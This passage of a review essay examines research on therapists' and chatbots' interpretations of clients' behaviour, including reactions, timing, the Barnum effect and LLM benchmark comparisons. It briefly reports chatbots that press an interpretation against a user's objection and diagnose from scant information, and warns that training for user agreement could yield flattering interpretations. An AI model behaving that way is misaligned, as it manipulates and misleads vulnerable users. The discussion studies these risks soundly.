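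Piper's group saw much the same thing in sessions with patients who dropped out, although those therapists were making transference interpretations and Castonguay's were teaching a cognitive model. The same behaviour in two such different therapies suggests that insisting may be a problem whichever explanation the therapist offers. But Castonguay's evidence is also correlational.

A chatbot could make this mistake while sounding kind. If the woman writes, "No, I was just tired," it might reply that tiredness is often how the body protects us from rejection, treating her objection as evidence for its interpretation.

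Persisting with an interpretation that a patient resists can sometimes work. In a transcript from *Exploring Conversational and Physiological Aspects of Psychotherapy Talk*, a woman says she must accept that her father will never praise her. Her therapist replies that she can't yet accept how angry this makes her. The woman purses her mouth and repeats that she must accept her father's lack of praise because it won't change. The therapist says "Yes, but", and adds that the woman needs her father's recognition and gets angry when she doesn't receive it. The woman nods, looks down, and says that she gets angry with herself too.

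That last remark is her own contribution, so she did use the idea in the end. In the second attempt, the therapist repeated the point about anger but also added something about what the woman wanted. The therapist could also see her nod. A chatbot making a second attempt would have to rely on her first reply alone, which reads like a refusal.

We can't tell from a single excerpt how often a second attempt works. The evidence about interpreting too early isn't much stronger. *Training implications of harmful effects* advises supervisors to take premature interpretation seriously as a possible source of harm, but the advice is tentative because it is based on clinical observation and theory.

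### What clients type back

All the sequence studies so far used spoken therapy. Text counselling is much closer to a chatbot's situation, because the counsellor can't see or hear the client either. For *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected 2,382 sessions of about 50 minutes from a Chinese platform where professional counsellors wrote to clients. Trained coders labelled 520 of them.

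The coders found 2,209 interpretations, about 7.5% of the labels for counsellors. They defined interpretation almost exactly as Hill does, but their example is gentle. In it, the counsellor suggests that comparing yourself with others makes you dissatisfied, and adds that everyone grows at their own pace.

Li and colleagues grouped interpretations with other "challenging" strategies, such as pointing out contradictions and inviting the client to try something new. Clients reacted negatively after 4.77% of challenging remarks, compared with 2.87% of supporting ones. Li and colleagues show reactions to interpretations only in a chart, with no separate percentage.

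The study reports how similar clients' reactions to different strategies were, using a distance that is zero when clients react in identical proportions. Reactions to interpretations were most like reactions to invitations to try something new (0.12). They were less like reactions to questions that invited the client to take a new perspective (0.31), the study's closest equivalent to a probe for insight. Perhaps clients treat an interpretation as a kind of advice, which they can take or refuse, whereas they have to come up with an answer to a question.

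The negative rate was below 5%, but Li and colleagues counted every expression of agreement as a positive reaction. The clients' 3,789 confirmations averaged 3.5 Chinese characters. When clients developed the idea, which the coders called "extending", they wrote about 33 characters. Some of the short confirmations probably meant little more than "yeah, maybe", so the study can't show how often clients merely tolerated an interpretation.

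The most common negative reaction by far was "defending", where the client holds on to their original view. Both defending and extending after a challenge became more common later in the session. Clients who had already reacted badly, even to support, were more likely to defend than to extend when the counsellor next challenged them. This may be because some clients are more argumentative than others, but a chatbot can use the pattern without knowing the cause. If the woman has just dismissed a sympathetic remark, it is a poor moment to offer her an explanation of her behaviour.

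In the *CARE* study, Li and colleagues applied their model to 2,236 sessions from the same source, including 300 with coded strategies and reactions. They don't report reactions to interpretations separately either. Predicted alliance was higher in sessions where clients responded well to challenges, and much lower where they responded badly to support. Bad responses to challenges were not significantly linked to predicted alliance.

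The alliance scores in this analysis were the model's predictions from the transcripts, so they offer only limited reassurance about a chatbot whose interpretation is sometimes rejected. If a transcript includes a complaint about the counsellor's sympathy, the model will predict a poor bond, whatever the client felt. Clients' own ratings are better evidence. In the 2023 study, clients gave sessions an average of 16.1 out of 20 for how much they had helped, and 15.5 if the session included any defending. The difference is small, so one argument about an interpretation probably doesn't ruin a session.

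### Signs in the woman's next messages

The chatbot shouldn't judge by the first reply alone, since the effects in Milbrath's study lasted three to five turns and the young man who said "Yes maybe" began to explain himself one turn later. It should also compare the woman's replies with how she usually writes, because four words may be a long message for some people.

The signs below combine the reactions Li and colleagues coded with the indirect confirmations Freud looked for. Nobody has tested the list as a whole. The signs describe how she uses the remark about cancelling, but they don't prove it correct, because she can make good use of a wrong idea.

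| Response | Sign in text | Example | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | She adds an example of her own | "I did the same with my sister's birthday" | She is trying to be a good user |
| Used | She corrects the idea and carries on with it | "Not turned down. More that I'd be a nuisance" | She is politely replacing it |
| Used | She names a feeling she hadn't mentioned | "It actually really stung" | The feeling was there anyway, and any kind remark would have brought it out |
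| Used | She returns to it later without a prompt | "Nearly cancelled on Jo today, then didn't" | She is reporting news, and the remark played no part |
| Tolerated | She agrees briefly and adds nothing | "yeah, maybe" | She is thinking, or busy |
| Tolerated | She praises the remark and stops | "wow, that's so true" | She was impressed and will come back to it |
| Tolerated | She agrees and changes the subject | "Probably. Anyway, the boiler's broken again" | The boiler is more urgent |
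| Tolerated | Her replies become shorter than usual | "ok" | She is on a bus |
| Rejected | She gives another reason | "No, I was just tired" | She was just tired |
| Rejected | She repeats her first account | "Like I said, I didn't feel like going" | The chatbot's wording confused her |
| Rejected | She complains or becomes sarcastic | "Thanks, didn't ask for therapy" | She objects to being interpreted, whether or not the idea is right |
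| Rejected | She turns it against herself | "Great, so I ruin everything" | She accepts the idea, but in a form that hurts her |

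## Short experiments on being told about oneself

Recordings of ordinary therapy rarely show whether an interpretation caused the client's reaction. Researchers can test this by deciding in advance what the therapist will say. Most of these experiments are brief and many use students, so they provide more evidence about immediate reactions than about recovery.

### Switching resistance on and off

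Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, first studied videotapes of ordinary therapy. Clients were more likely to be uncooperative right after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely right after the therapist supported them or helped the conversation along. The researchers then ran single-case experiments with an ABAB design, in which a therapist alternates between two ways of working, using each twice. Resistance rose when the therapists switched to teaching and confronting. The design compares each client only with themselves, and repeating the switch makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

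Neither the challenge nor the psychoeducation is quite an interpretation. Of the six replies the chatbot could make about Maya, confronting is closest to the challenge and teaching is closest to the psychoeducation. A chatbot that explains how avoidance works instead of interpreting Maya's behaviour may still annoy her.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the resistance did lasting harm. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan followed clients for a year in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993). They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up with a confrontational counselling style, the same check-up with a client-centred style, or a waiting list. The confrontational style produced significantly more resistance, and clients who resisted more had worse outcomes a year later. Clients whose therapists confronted them more were also drinking more at that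 point (a correlation of 0.65).

The researchers randomized the counselling style, and the two styles didn't differ in their overall effect on drinking, which fell by 57% within six weeks across the study. The trial therefore doesn't show that confrontation made people drink. The correlation of 0.65 could arise because therapists confronted the clients who were least willing to change. But with groups of about 14 people, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least about one standard deviation, so it doesn't rule out harm either.

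### Who pushes back

Some people dislike direction more than others, a trait called reactance. In *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, Beutler, Edwards and Someah (2018) combined 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and found that highly reactant patients did better with less directive therapists (*d* = 0.79). Patients low in reactance did better with more directive therapists, though to a lesser degree. A chatbot that never offers an explanation may therefore serve some users poorly.

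*Resistance/Reactance Level* (Beutler, Harwood and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the analysis, treats interpretation as directive because the therapist, not the patient, is the main source of change. Its 12 studies measured reactance in very different ways, including personality questionnaires, ratings of anger and a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. For one of Piper's trials, the measure was the quality of the patient's object relations. By that measure, the patients who gained most from transference interpretations in FEST would count as resistant patients who need a less directive therapist.

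The average effect in this version was 0.82, but it depends heavily on one alcoholism trial, Project MATCH. Four of the 12 entries, with 586 of the 1,102 patients, come from publications connected with that trial, and some patients may appear more than once. Weighted by sample size, those four entries average about 0.99 and the other eight about 0.64. An effect of 0.64 is still sizeable, though individual results ranged from 0.14 to 1.40.

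None of this establishes when a chatbot should offer an interpretation. Beutler and colleagues acknowledge that no measure reliably predicts when a tendency to resist will become open opposition. If the woman often bristles at advice, the chatbot has reason to be careful with her in general, by asking more and explaining less.

### How far to depart from the person's own view

In the 1980s Charles Claiborn, Stanley Strong and others tested the idea that interpretations work because they differ from what the client already believes, whatever theory they come from. An interpretation that is too close to the client's view adds nothing, and one that is too far from it may be hard to accept. In 1989 Heppner and Claiborn reviewed three of these experiments, each with two sessions of counselling, in *Social Influence Research in Counseling*.

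| Problem and year | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procrastination, 1981 | Whether the interpretation agreed with the client's own view of the problem | Interpretations that agreed raised clients' expectations of change more, and clients procrastinated marginally less |
| Negative emotions, 1983 | New words for events (a small departure), a new link between events (a large one), or no interpretation | Both kinds gave clients more sense of control than no interpretation; the large departure helped marginally more with the emotions |
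| Negative emotions, 1985 | Whether the cause offered, character or circumstances, matched the client's usual way of explaining things | No real difference |

Calling the woman's cancellation "protecting yourself" would give her a new word for what she did, and connecting it with the two days of waiting would give her a new link.

Heppner and Claiborn tentatively favour interpretations that differ moderately from the client's own view. Their caution is sensible, since one experiment leans towards a small difference, one towards a large one and one towards neither. They also criticise this field for copying the methods of laboratory psychology with little concern for whether the results apply to real counselling.

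They are more confident that interpretations with quite different content work about equally well, and better than no interpretation. This is another difficulty for the Tally Argument, because clients who blame their character can improve as much as those who blame their circumstances.

### Causes a person can change

The content of an explanation made more difference in Forsyth and Forsyth's *Internality, Controllability, and the Effectiveness of Attributional Interpretations in Counseling* (1982). They had 82 students chat in pairs for ten minutes, then showed each student a fake, unfriendly rating supposedly from their partner. An experimenter gave one of four explanations for the rating or said nothing.

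The students differed in their locus of control. People with an internal locus think that what happens to them depends mainly on their own efforts and abilities, while people with an external locus give more weight to luck and other people. The table shows how the students with an internal locus judged the rating they had received. Higher scores on the nine-point scale mean the rating seemed less negative to them.

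| Explanation for the bad rating | Average score |
|---|---|
| Something you did, which you can usually control | 2.75 |
| Nothing said | 2.00 |
| The situation, which you can't control | 1.87 |
| The situation, which you can usually control | 1.55 |
| Your personality, which you can't do anything about | 1.45 |

The two worst explanations were significantly worse than saying nothing, but the best wasn't significantly better. For students with an external locus, none of the explanations differed reliably from saying nothing. The groups had only six to eleven students each, so the exact order could easily change in a repeat.

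The result is still a reason to avoid some wordings. Telling the woman "You have an avoidant personality" gives her a cause she can't do much about, whereas "When a reply is slow, you tend to decide the evening is off" describes something she could do differently next time.

In a second experiment, 24 students who felt anxious around other people had two interviews a week apart. Some heard that they could control their anxiety, and others heard that everyone feels it and some people learn to cope. Both groups felt better afterwards, but every student heard an explanation, so they might have improved without one. Among those who heard that they could control their anxiety, students with a more internal locus of control improved more on two of the four measures. Wilson and Linville (1982), in *Improving the Academic Performance of College Freshmen*, wrote that few experiments had shown that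 treatments based on changing people's explanations work.

### Varying the moment at random

*Attribution Therapy* (Altmaier, Leary and colleagues, 1979) describes an earlier experiment with much the same set-up that also randomized when the explanation came. In it, 112 students each talked to an actor posing as a fellow student. The actor then wrote that the student's ideas "were not very exciting" and that it had been hard to pay attention. The experimenter's explanation was that students tend to judge each other too harshly after a brief meeting. Some students heard this before they read the criticism, some immediately afterwards, some when they had almost finished a questionnaire about themselves, and some not at all.

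Students with an internal locus of control rated themselves higher when the explanation came late than when it came immediately (0.15 against −0.29 on a standardized score). Altmaier and colleagues suggest that these students needed time to assess the situation for themselves before someone else's explanation could relieve them, an idea in line with Freud's and Winnicott's views. But for students with an external locus, the averages went the other way (−0.32 when the explanation came late, −0.02 when it was immediate).

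Explaining early did better on a different measure. Students with an internal locus volunteered for an average of 4.6 further interviews if they heard the explanation beforehand, 3.6 if they heard it late and 2.5 if they never heard it.

When giving the late explanation, the experimenter also pretended to have forgotten it, destroyed the student's questionnaire and asked the student to start again. The researchers admit that this made the explanation seem especially important, so the benefit may not have come from the delay. The delay also lasted only minutes, and the explanation was a comforting one about the critic, more like telling the woman that people are often slow to text back than telling her why she cancels.

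The explanation also gave a false account of what had happened, since the actor gave every student the same criticism, but it still helped some of them.

### Agreeing with a description written for nobody

People can find a description of themselves convincing even when its author knew nothing about them. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies and ambitions. A week later he handed each a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The students didn't know that all the sketches were identical and that most of the statements came from a newsstand astrology book.

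On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true and rated the sketch 4.3 out of 5 for how well it described their basic characteristics. Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, and lecture slides on it put the average rating in replications from the 1970s and 1980s at 4.2.

Nearly all the students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves and sometimes doubted their decisions. Fewer accepted the less flattering claims. Eighteen agreed that their sexual adjustment had presented problems, and 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

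The students' faith in the questionnaire hardly depended on how well the sketch fitted them. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2 out of 5, but still rated the questionnaire 4. A chatbot user might similarly dismiss one remark about herself but still find the chatbot insightful.

Forer was making fun of astrologers, but he was also warning clinicians who check an interpretation by asking the client whether it is right. Most of his statements were probably true of most of the students, which is why their agreement was useless as a check. He wanted clinicians to make predictions that would distinguish one client from another. "You sometimes pull back when you're afraid of being hurt" doesn't do that, and adding Maya's name only makes it sound more specific.

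Suppose the chatbot's remark about cancelling has a 40% chance of being right. Suppose also that the woman would always accept a correct remark, and would accept a mistaken one 78% of the time, the rate at which Forer's students accepted his statements. By Bayes' rule, her "yes" raises the chance that the remark is right only to about 46%. Forer's statements were often true, so people may accept mistaken interpretations less often than that. Even so, a "yes" is strong evidence only if people usually say "no" to mistaken interpretations.

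Agreement is an equally poor sign of good timing. Forer handed out his sketches on a quiz day because he could then seat the students two places apart. Of the 39 students, 35 agreed that they were insecure inside, though that day can't have been the right time for all of them to read it.

Three weeks later, Forer asked 32 of the students to recall how they had rated the sketch. Eight remembered giving it a lower score than they actually had, and none remembered a higher one. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem after the embarrassment of being fooled. If so, users' memories of whether an interpretation convinced them won't be reliable weeks later either.

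### When the description comes from an AI

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, with AI as one of the supposed sources. Their 238 participants filled in astrology and personality questionnaires and played an investment game. They then read fictitious predictions about their investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half the participants got favourable predictions and half got unfavourable ones.

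Participants rated the validity of the predictions on a seven-point scale. In the statistical model, a woman with a bachelor's degree and average scores on the other traits would give a favourable AI prediction an estimated 5.10. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI, while personality psychology scored about the same as AI. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones, and the researchers found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were more sceptical.

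Participants rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points lower for validity than favourable ones (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), although they were no less true. The size of this effect is worrying because if a company trained a chatbot to make interpretations that users agree with, it would probably learn to make flattering ones, such as "You cancel because you give so much to other people." *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) raises a related concern, that unearned praise from AI could give students a false sense of achievement.

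The participants saw only fictitious predictions, so the experiment can't show how well people distinguish them from genuine ones. The predictions were also about investing, and judging those is very different from being told why you avoid your friends.

Knowing that the words come from a machine can also make people like them less. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated the effect of who wrote a supportive message from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI, even though the label didn't change how well the message fitted them.

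Forer's students had asked for their sketches, and Lee and colleagues' participants knew they would be judging predictions. The woman has only told the chatbot that she cancelled on Maya. Research on reactance suggests she might be less receptive to an uninvited remark, but none of these experiments measured how people react when a chatbot volunteers a motive for their behavior during a conversation.

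### Memories that follow an interpretation

Experiments on suggestion support Grünbaum's doubt that a patient's new memories can confirm an interpretation. In *Dream interpretation and false beliefs* (1999), Giuliana Mazzoni and colleagues had a clinician interpret people's dreams as signs of an upsetting experience before the age of three, such as being lost for a long time. The participants had earlier said that nothing like this had happened to them, but after the interpretation most became more confident that it had.

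Suggestion can make people more confident that an event happened without making them remember it, and researchers disagree about how often it produces a full memory. In 2017, Alan Scoboria and colleagues re-coded 423 transcripts from eight experiments that had suggested invented childhood events to people. They classed 30% as false memories and found that another 23% showed some acceptance of the event. Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews reviewed such experiments the same year and, using a stricter standard, put full memories at about 15%. Experimenters usually repeat the suggestion and often claim that a relative has confirmed the event, so one remark from a chatbot should have a weaker effect.

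A chatbot can distort memory when set up to do so. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Samantha Chan, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked them questions, some of them misleading. People questioned by a language-model chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered similar questions in a survey. The false memories were still there a week later. However, these memories were about a stranger's crime rather than the participants' own feelings, and the researchers wrote the misleading questions on purpose. A companion chatbot could ask a misleading question by accident, such as "How did it feel when you realised Maya was rejecting you?"

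This weakens one of the better signs that the woman has made use of the remark about cancelling. If she replies, "It actually really stung", she may be describing what she felt during those two days or working out what she must have felt if the chatbot is right. Once she has heard the interpretation, neither she nor the chatbot can easily tell which. So the chatbot should ask what those two days were like before it offers an interpretation.

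## How models interpret compared with clinicians, from transcripts

Who has been leading the conversation partly determines whether a chatbot would ask the woman about those two days or explain them to her. Baldo and colleagues compared human therapists with three recent models by sorting their turns into ten kinds of move: interpretations, questions, reflections, challenges, psychoeducation, setting goals, planning next steps, practising a skill, encouraging change, and checking how the conversation is going.

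All eight researchers are affiliated with Sword Health, a digital health company with a commercial interest in showing that AI can behave more like a clinician. The paper proposes a method for making it do so. The researchers can't share the human transcripts because they are under licence, so anyone checking the comparison will need their own access.

### Following a clinician and leading alone

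The human sessions were recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy and closely related treatments, and some were demonstrations made for training. In the first experiment, a model received a recorded session up to a therapist's turn and wrote the next reply. The researchers then replaced the model's reply with the therapist's before asking for the next one, so the model never had to deal with the effects of its own remarks.

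In the second experiment, the models led whole sessions with simulated clients played by another language model. The 40 clients had problems such as grief and burnout, and nine of them struggled with social exclusion and belonging.

The table shows the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged across Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2. A turn can contain more than one move.

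| Move | Clinicians | Models continuing clinicians' sessions | Models leading sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Question | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Reflection or other sign of understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Challenge | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Practising a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |

When the models continued a clinician's session, they mostly asked questions. In one session, a client said that the recent end of their marriage had caused depression and anxiety. The clinician suggested starting with the depression. Of 16 replies from the models, 14 only asked for more information, such as how long ago the divorce had happened.

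The models averaged 1.6% for interpretations, but GLM interpreted about as often as the clinicians, while Sonnet and GPT rarely did. If GLM's rate was exactly 3.4%, the other two would average about 0.7%, or roughly one interpretation every 140 turns.

When the models led, their average rate of interpretation rose to 14.3% of turns, about four times the clinicians' rate. In a session with 50 therapist turns, that would be about seven interpretations instead of one or two. Sonnet had rarely interpreted in the clinicians' sessions, but when it led, it interpreted more often than the clinicians did.

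### Why leading might change the rate

Baldo and colleagues suggest that without a human therapist's example to follow, the models may rely more on the clinician role described in their instructions. They call the evidence inconclusive, and the two experiments also differed in other ways.

The models' instructions were to explore underlying emotions and "connect to patterns", which is close to asking for interpretations. In the simulated sessions, the models also had notes on what each client had discussed before, which gave them more material to connect.

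The simulated clients also weren't allowed to leave early. They had to send at least 40 messages and discuss at least four topics, and they were told to push back on the therapist's suggestions. A real user who dislikes the first interpretation can close the app before the second, so the experiment can't show whether people would tolerate seven.

The models seem to follow whoever is leading, judging by how they handled practising a skill. They continued an exercise that a clinician had begun almost as often as clinicians did, but hardly ever began one when they were leading. Baldo and colleagues also found that models tended to repeat the kind of move that had just occurred. If this applies to interpretations, a chatbot that interprets once becomes more likely to do it again, because its own remark is now part of the conversation.

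### Whether one turn in seven is too many

The leading models interpreted about as often as the psychodynamic therapists in Schut and colleagues' study, who did so in about 14% of their turns. Patients in that study tended to do worse when the share was larger. The rate of 14.3% is well above the 3.4% for cognitive behavioural therapists, who aren't known for interpreting much. The counsellors on the Chinese text platform fell in between, with interpretations making up about 7.5% of their labelled strategies.

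The way Baldo and colleagues counted also affects the comparison. They had another language model label the turns, with instructions to count a lone "okay" as a sign of understanding. Spoken therapy has many such turns, which lower the clinicians' share of interpretations. But even if a third of the clinicians' turns were like this, interpretations would make up only about 5% of the rest.

A second rule could undercount the models' interpretations because it labels a link as a sign of understanding if either speaker has already mentioned it during the session. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that she cancels before Maya can turn her down, then repeats this twice after she disagrees. This would count as one interpretation and two signs of understanding. These counts can't detect the habit of pressing an explanation harder, which Castonguay's and Piper's groups both saw in therapies that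 were going badly.

### What the curves show about timing

Baldo and colleagues plotted how often each move occurred at each point in a session. When Sonnet continued the clinicians' sessions, it offered interpretations about as often as the clinicians did throughout. When Sonnet led the sessions itself, the researchers describe a broad increase above the clinicians' rate. They mention no peak around the middle of the session, where clinical advice would place interpretations. Plans for next steps, by contrast, became steadily more common towards the end.

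The clinicians' curve is a weak standard for timing because it is based on few interpretations. If 3.4% of therapist turns are interpretations, 19 sessions of 50 such turns each would contain about 32. That is about three for each tenth of a session, so one talkative therapist could create a peak.

The curves also can't show whether an interpretation suited what the client had just said. The nearest measure is how often a model chose the same move as the clinician at the same turn. When Baldo and colleagues let the models try four times, in 55% of turns at least one reply matched the clinician's move, as identified by most of the human raters. But clinicians showed understanding in more than half of their turns, so a model could match many of those and still miss every turn in which the clinician interpreted. Even GLM, which interpreted about as often as the clinicians, may have done so at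 different moments.

The experiment also didn't compare early and late stages of a relationship. The models were told that they had already met the client, so the results don't show whether they would have held back from interpreting with a new client.

### Offering the moves as tools

Baldo and colleagues then gave the models each move as a tool, a function that a model can call while preparing its reply. The model had to call at least one tool before every turn, and the tool returned brief advice on how to make that move. A model therefore had to select the interpretation tool before offering an interpretation.

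This reduced the average gap between the models' shares and the clinicians' across all the moves from 7.8 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT's gap fell most, from 9.3 to 2.2, and Sonnet's fell least, from 9.5 to 7.5. Putting the same descriptions in the instructions, without tools, only reduced the average gap to 7.3.

Most of the improvement came from asking fewer questions and reflecting more. The effect on interpretations depended on who was leading:

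| Percentage of turns with an interpretation | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Models continuing clinicians' sessions | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Models leading sessions | 14.3 | 14.3 |

The tools may have prompted the models to consider interpretation, which would explain why the models used it more in the clinicians' sessions. The tools did not reduce interpretations in sessions the models led.

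The halved gap also applies to the clinicians' sessions. In the sessions that the models led, the same calculation on the average shares shows the gap narrowing from about 5.8 to 4.8 points. A company could therefore truthfully say that the tools bring its chatbot much closer to human clinicians, even though its users receive as many interpretations as before.

A model that interprets more like a clinician isn't necessarily better for clients. Baldo and colleagues measured no outcomes and state that they are describing the models' behaviour, not judging it.

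### How instructions can reverse the result

*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) used much the same method on real sessions and found almost the opposite of sparing interpretation, which suggests that models don't simply follow the human therapist. The researchers recorded 34 sessions between an addiction psychiatrist in Bengaluru and people seeking help with substance use. Three models wrote alternative replies for every therapist turn, under detailed instructions to practise motivational interviewing.

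In Bengaluru, these models gave more than 2.8 reflections for every question, while the psychiatrist gave 1.2. Complex reflections, which add a guess at an unspoken meaning and can be mild interpretations, made up 96% of the models' reflections and 39% of the psychiatrist's. In Baldo and colleagues' first experiment, the models gave about 0.3 reflections for every question.

The psychiatrist mostly used simple reflections. The models were given these reflections but still added meaning almost every time, so their instructions seem to have influenced them more than the psychiatrist's example did. The comparison isn't exact because Jha and colleagues tested older models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Gemma 3).

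Jha and colleagues count the models' 96% as better than the psychiatrist's 39%. Under the scoring system they used, 40% is fair and 50% or more is good, and therapists lose no points for never simply repeating what the client said. The psychiatrist's typical reply was also only seven words long, which left little room to suggest a hidden meaning, while the models' typical replies were 27 to 46 words long.

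### Replies that fit but differ

In a related study from Toronto, *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how closely a model's next reply resembles the therapist's. They took 154 sessions from public videos, some of them role-plays, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write a reply for each of 3,706 therapist turns.

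The replies averaged 0.29 on a measure of how closely their meaning matched the therapists' replies, where 0 is no similarity and 1 is a perfect match. They averaged 0.72 on a second automated score, also from 0 to 1, for how well a reply suited the conversation. Both scores fell very slightly as sessions went on. The replies were much longer than the therapists'. Where the two differed most, the therapist was often clarifying something or ending the session while the model went on reflecting.

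The study by Teferra and colleagues didn't count interpretations. Its scores are also hard to judge because it didn't test replies from a second therapist, or replies taken from the wrong conversation, for comparison. Two good therapists might also score 0.29 against each other, since there is more than one reasonable reply to someone who has cancelled on a friend. The senior researcher, Venkat Bhat, told George and Gane (2026), in *Testing AI Therapy Responses Before They Reach Patients*, that the next step was to use real clinical data and human expert reviewers.

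### Advice where therapists ask

Baldo and colleagues credit Chiu and colleagues (2024) with an early attempt to classify what models say when acting as therapists. That study found that earlier chatbots, built on GPT-4 and Llama 2, often behaved in ways that resembled low-quality human therapy.

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 licensed therapists with seven chatbots available in May 2024. Both groups replied to the same two scripted clients, who sent five or six messages each. One client had a conflict between his girlfriend and his parents, and the other described depression and social anxiety and later became suicidal.

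| Average across both clients | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to say more about something specific | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Psychoeducation | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Naming the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

The chatbots gave more advice partly because they wrote more. They made about five suggestions per thousand words, compared with nearly eight for the therapists. But the client still has to read all seven of the chatbots' suggestions, and the chatbots asked for half as much detail despite writing more than three times as many words.

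The chatbots also drew conclusions from very little information. After two messages from the second client, Replika said the client's symptoms sounded like social anxiety. Half the therapists liked the wording because it described symptoms and made them seem common. The other half thought a client would hear it as a diagnosis, and one imagined the client asking how the chatbot could know.

A companion chatbot called Pi commented on the "anger and threats" of the first client's girlfriend and said the client deserved someone respectful. One therapist called this risky and possibly unfair to the girlfriend. A chatbot that has heard only the woman's side could criticise Maya in the same way, and the woman might prefer that to an interpretation of her own behaviour.

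Scholich and colleagues sent the clients' messages to ordinary chatbots, whereas Baldo and colleagues instructed their models to act as clinicians, write at most two sentences and do one thing per turn. They also told the models that a single question is a valid turn. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't establish that chatbots went from giving too much advice in 2024 to asking too many questions in 2026. Someone who opens a general assistant to draft an email and starts complaining about Maya is in a situation more like the one Scholich and colleagues tested, though with a much newer model.

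### Textbook labels and real repairs

A chatbot that upsets someone by interpreting too much could still recover if it noticed. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested both identifying ruptures and repairing them. They wrote 21 short user-chatbot conversations, each containing at least one kind of rupture. Three models and 22 clinicians and trainees then identified the ruptures, with each person judging seven conversations.

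| Agreement with the intended label | Models | Clinicians and trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Broad category (six options) | 100% | 73.4% |
| Exact type | 90.5% to 100% | 55.8% |

The models did so well partly because they could match each example with a definition they had been given. Lee and colleagues adapted the conversations from an existing manual for rating ruptures, took the correct answers from the same manual, and put its definitions in the models' instructions. Among the human participants, those who knew the rating system well chose the intended category 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the others. Years of clinical experience made no detectable difference.

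A reader can disagree with the manual and still be right. In one conversation, the intended label was defensiveness, a form of confrontation, but all seven trained people who judged it read the user's minimal replies as withdrawal, so the label may be wrong. The participants also said what else they would need to know, such as whether this user always writes short answers, whereas the models usually quoted a phrase and matched it to a category.

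The test also included no conversations without a rupture, so it can't show how often models raise false alarms. Suppose that five of every 100 user messages contain a rupture, and a model detects all five but also flags 20% of the other 95. Of its 24 alarms, 19 would be false. A chatbot that acted on these false alarms might apologise to the woman when she had typed "ok" only because she was on the bus.

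The models' repairs were less impressive, with participants rating them 2.99 out of 5 on average and no reliable overall difference between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many participants considered the replies a reasonable first step that wouldn't make things worse. The most common complaint was that the models moved on to solving the problem too quickly. Participants also objected that the replies assumed feelings the user hadn't expressed. One said the chatbot "just kind of assumes that this person's in a lot of pain".

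Such an assumption can be a small interpretation, made just after the user has shown that something is wrong. If the woman writes "Thanks, didn't ask for therapy" and the chatbot answers "I can hear how hurt you are", it has interpreted her again while trying to apologise.

The participants didn't always want less interpretation, though. One particularly liked the replies that named a pattern for the user. The human participants also used all ten of the manual's repair strategies, including linking the rupture to the person's other relationships, which the models hardly ever chose.

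Some of the haste came from the task, because Lee and colleagues asked the models to choose one strategy and write one sentence, while the participants could describe several steps and adjust them to the user's response. The participants didn't rate any repairs written by clinicians, so we don't know whether those would have scored much higher than 2.99.

### Too much, too little, or whoever leads

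By the clinicians' standard, Sonnet interpreted both too much and too little in the same paper, so the transcripts don't support a general claim that models do either. The more consistent finding is that the rate of interpretation depends on the set-up, including the previous speaker's example, the instructions and the notes about the client. Human therapists adapt to their setting too, but one who rarely interpreted would be unlikely to start doing it in every seventh turn because a colleague had left the room.

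The sessions that the models led are probably a better guide to the woman's case, because her chat contains no clinician's remarks for the chatbot to imitate, only its own earlier replies and three weeks of stored details. A therapeutic chatbot with similar instructions might therefore interpret her behaviour quite often, even if it seemed reserved when its developers tested it on transcripts of real therapy. Developers who saw only those test results might encourage it to interpret more and make the problem worse for users.

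## What is known from chatbots in use

Trials of therapeutic chatbots follow real people for weeks and store their messages, so unlike tests with simulated clients, they could show whether an interpretation helps or hurts someone a month later. So far the trials have produced plenty of evidence about symptoms, but very little about the interpretations the chatbots offered.

### What Therabot said to its users

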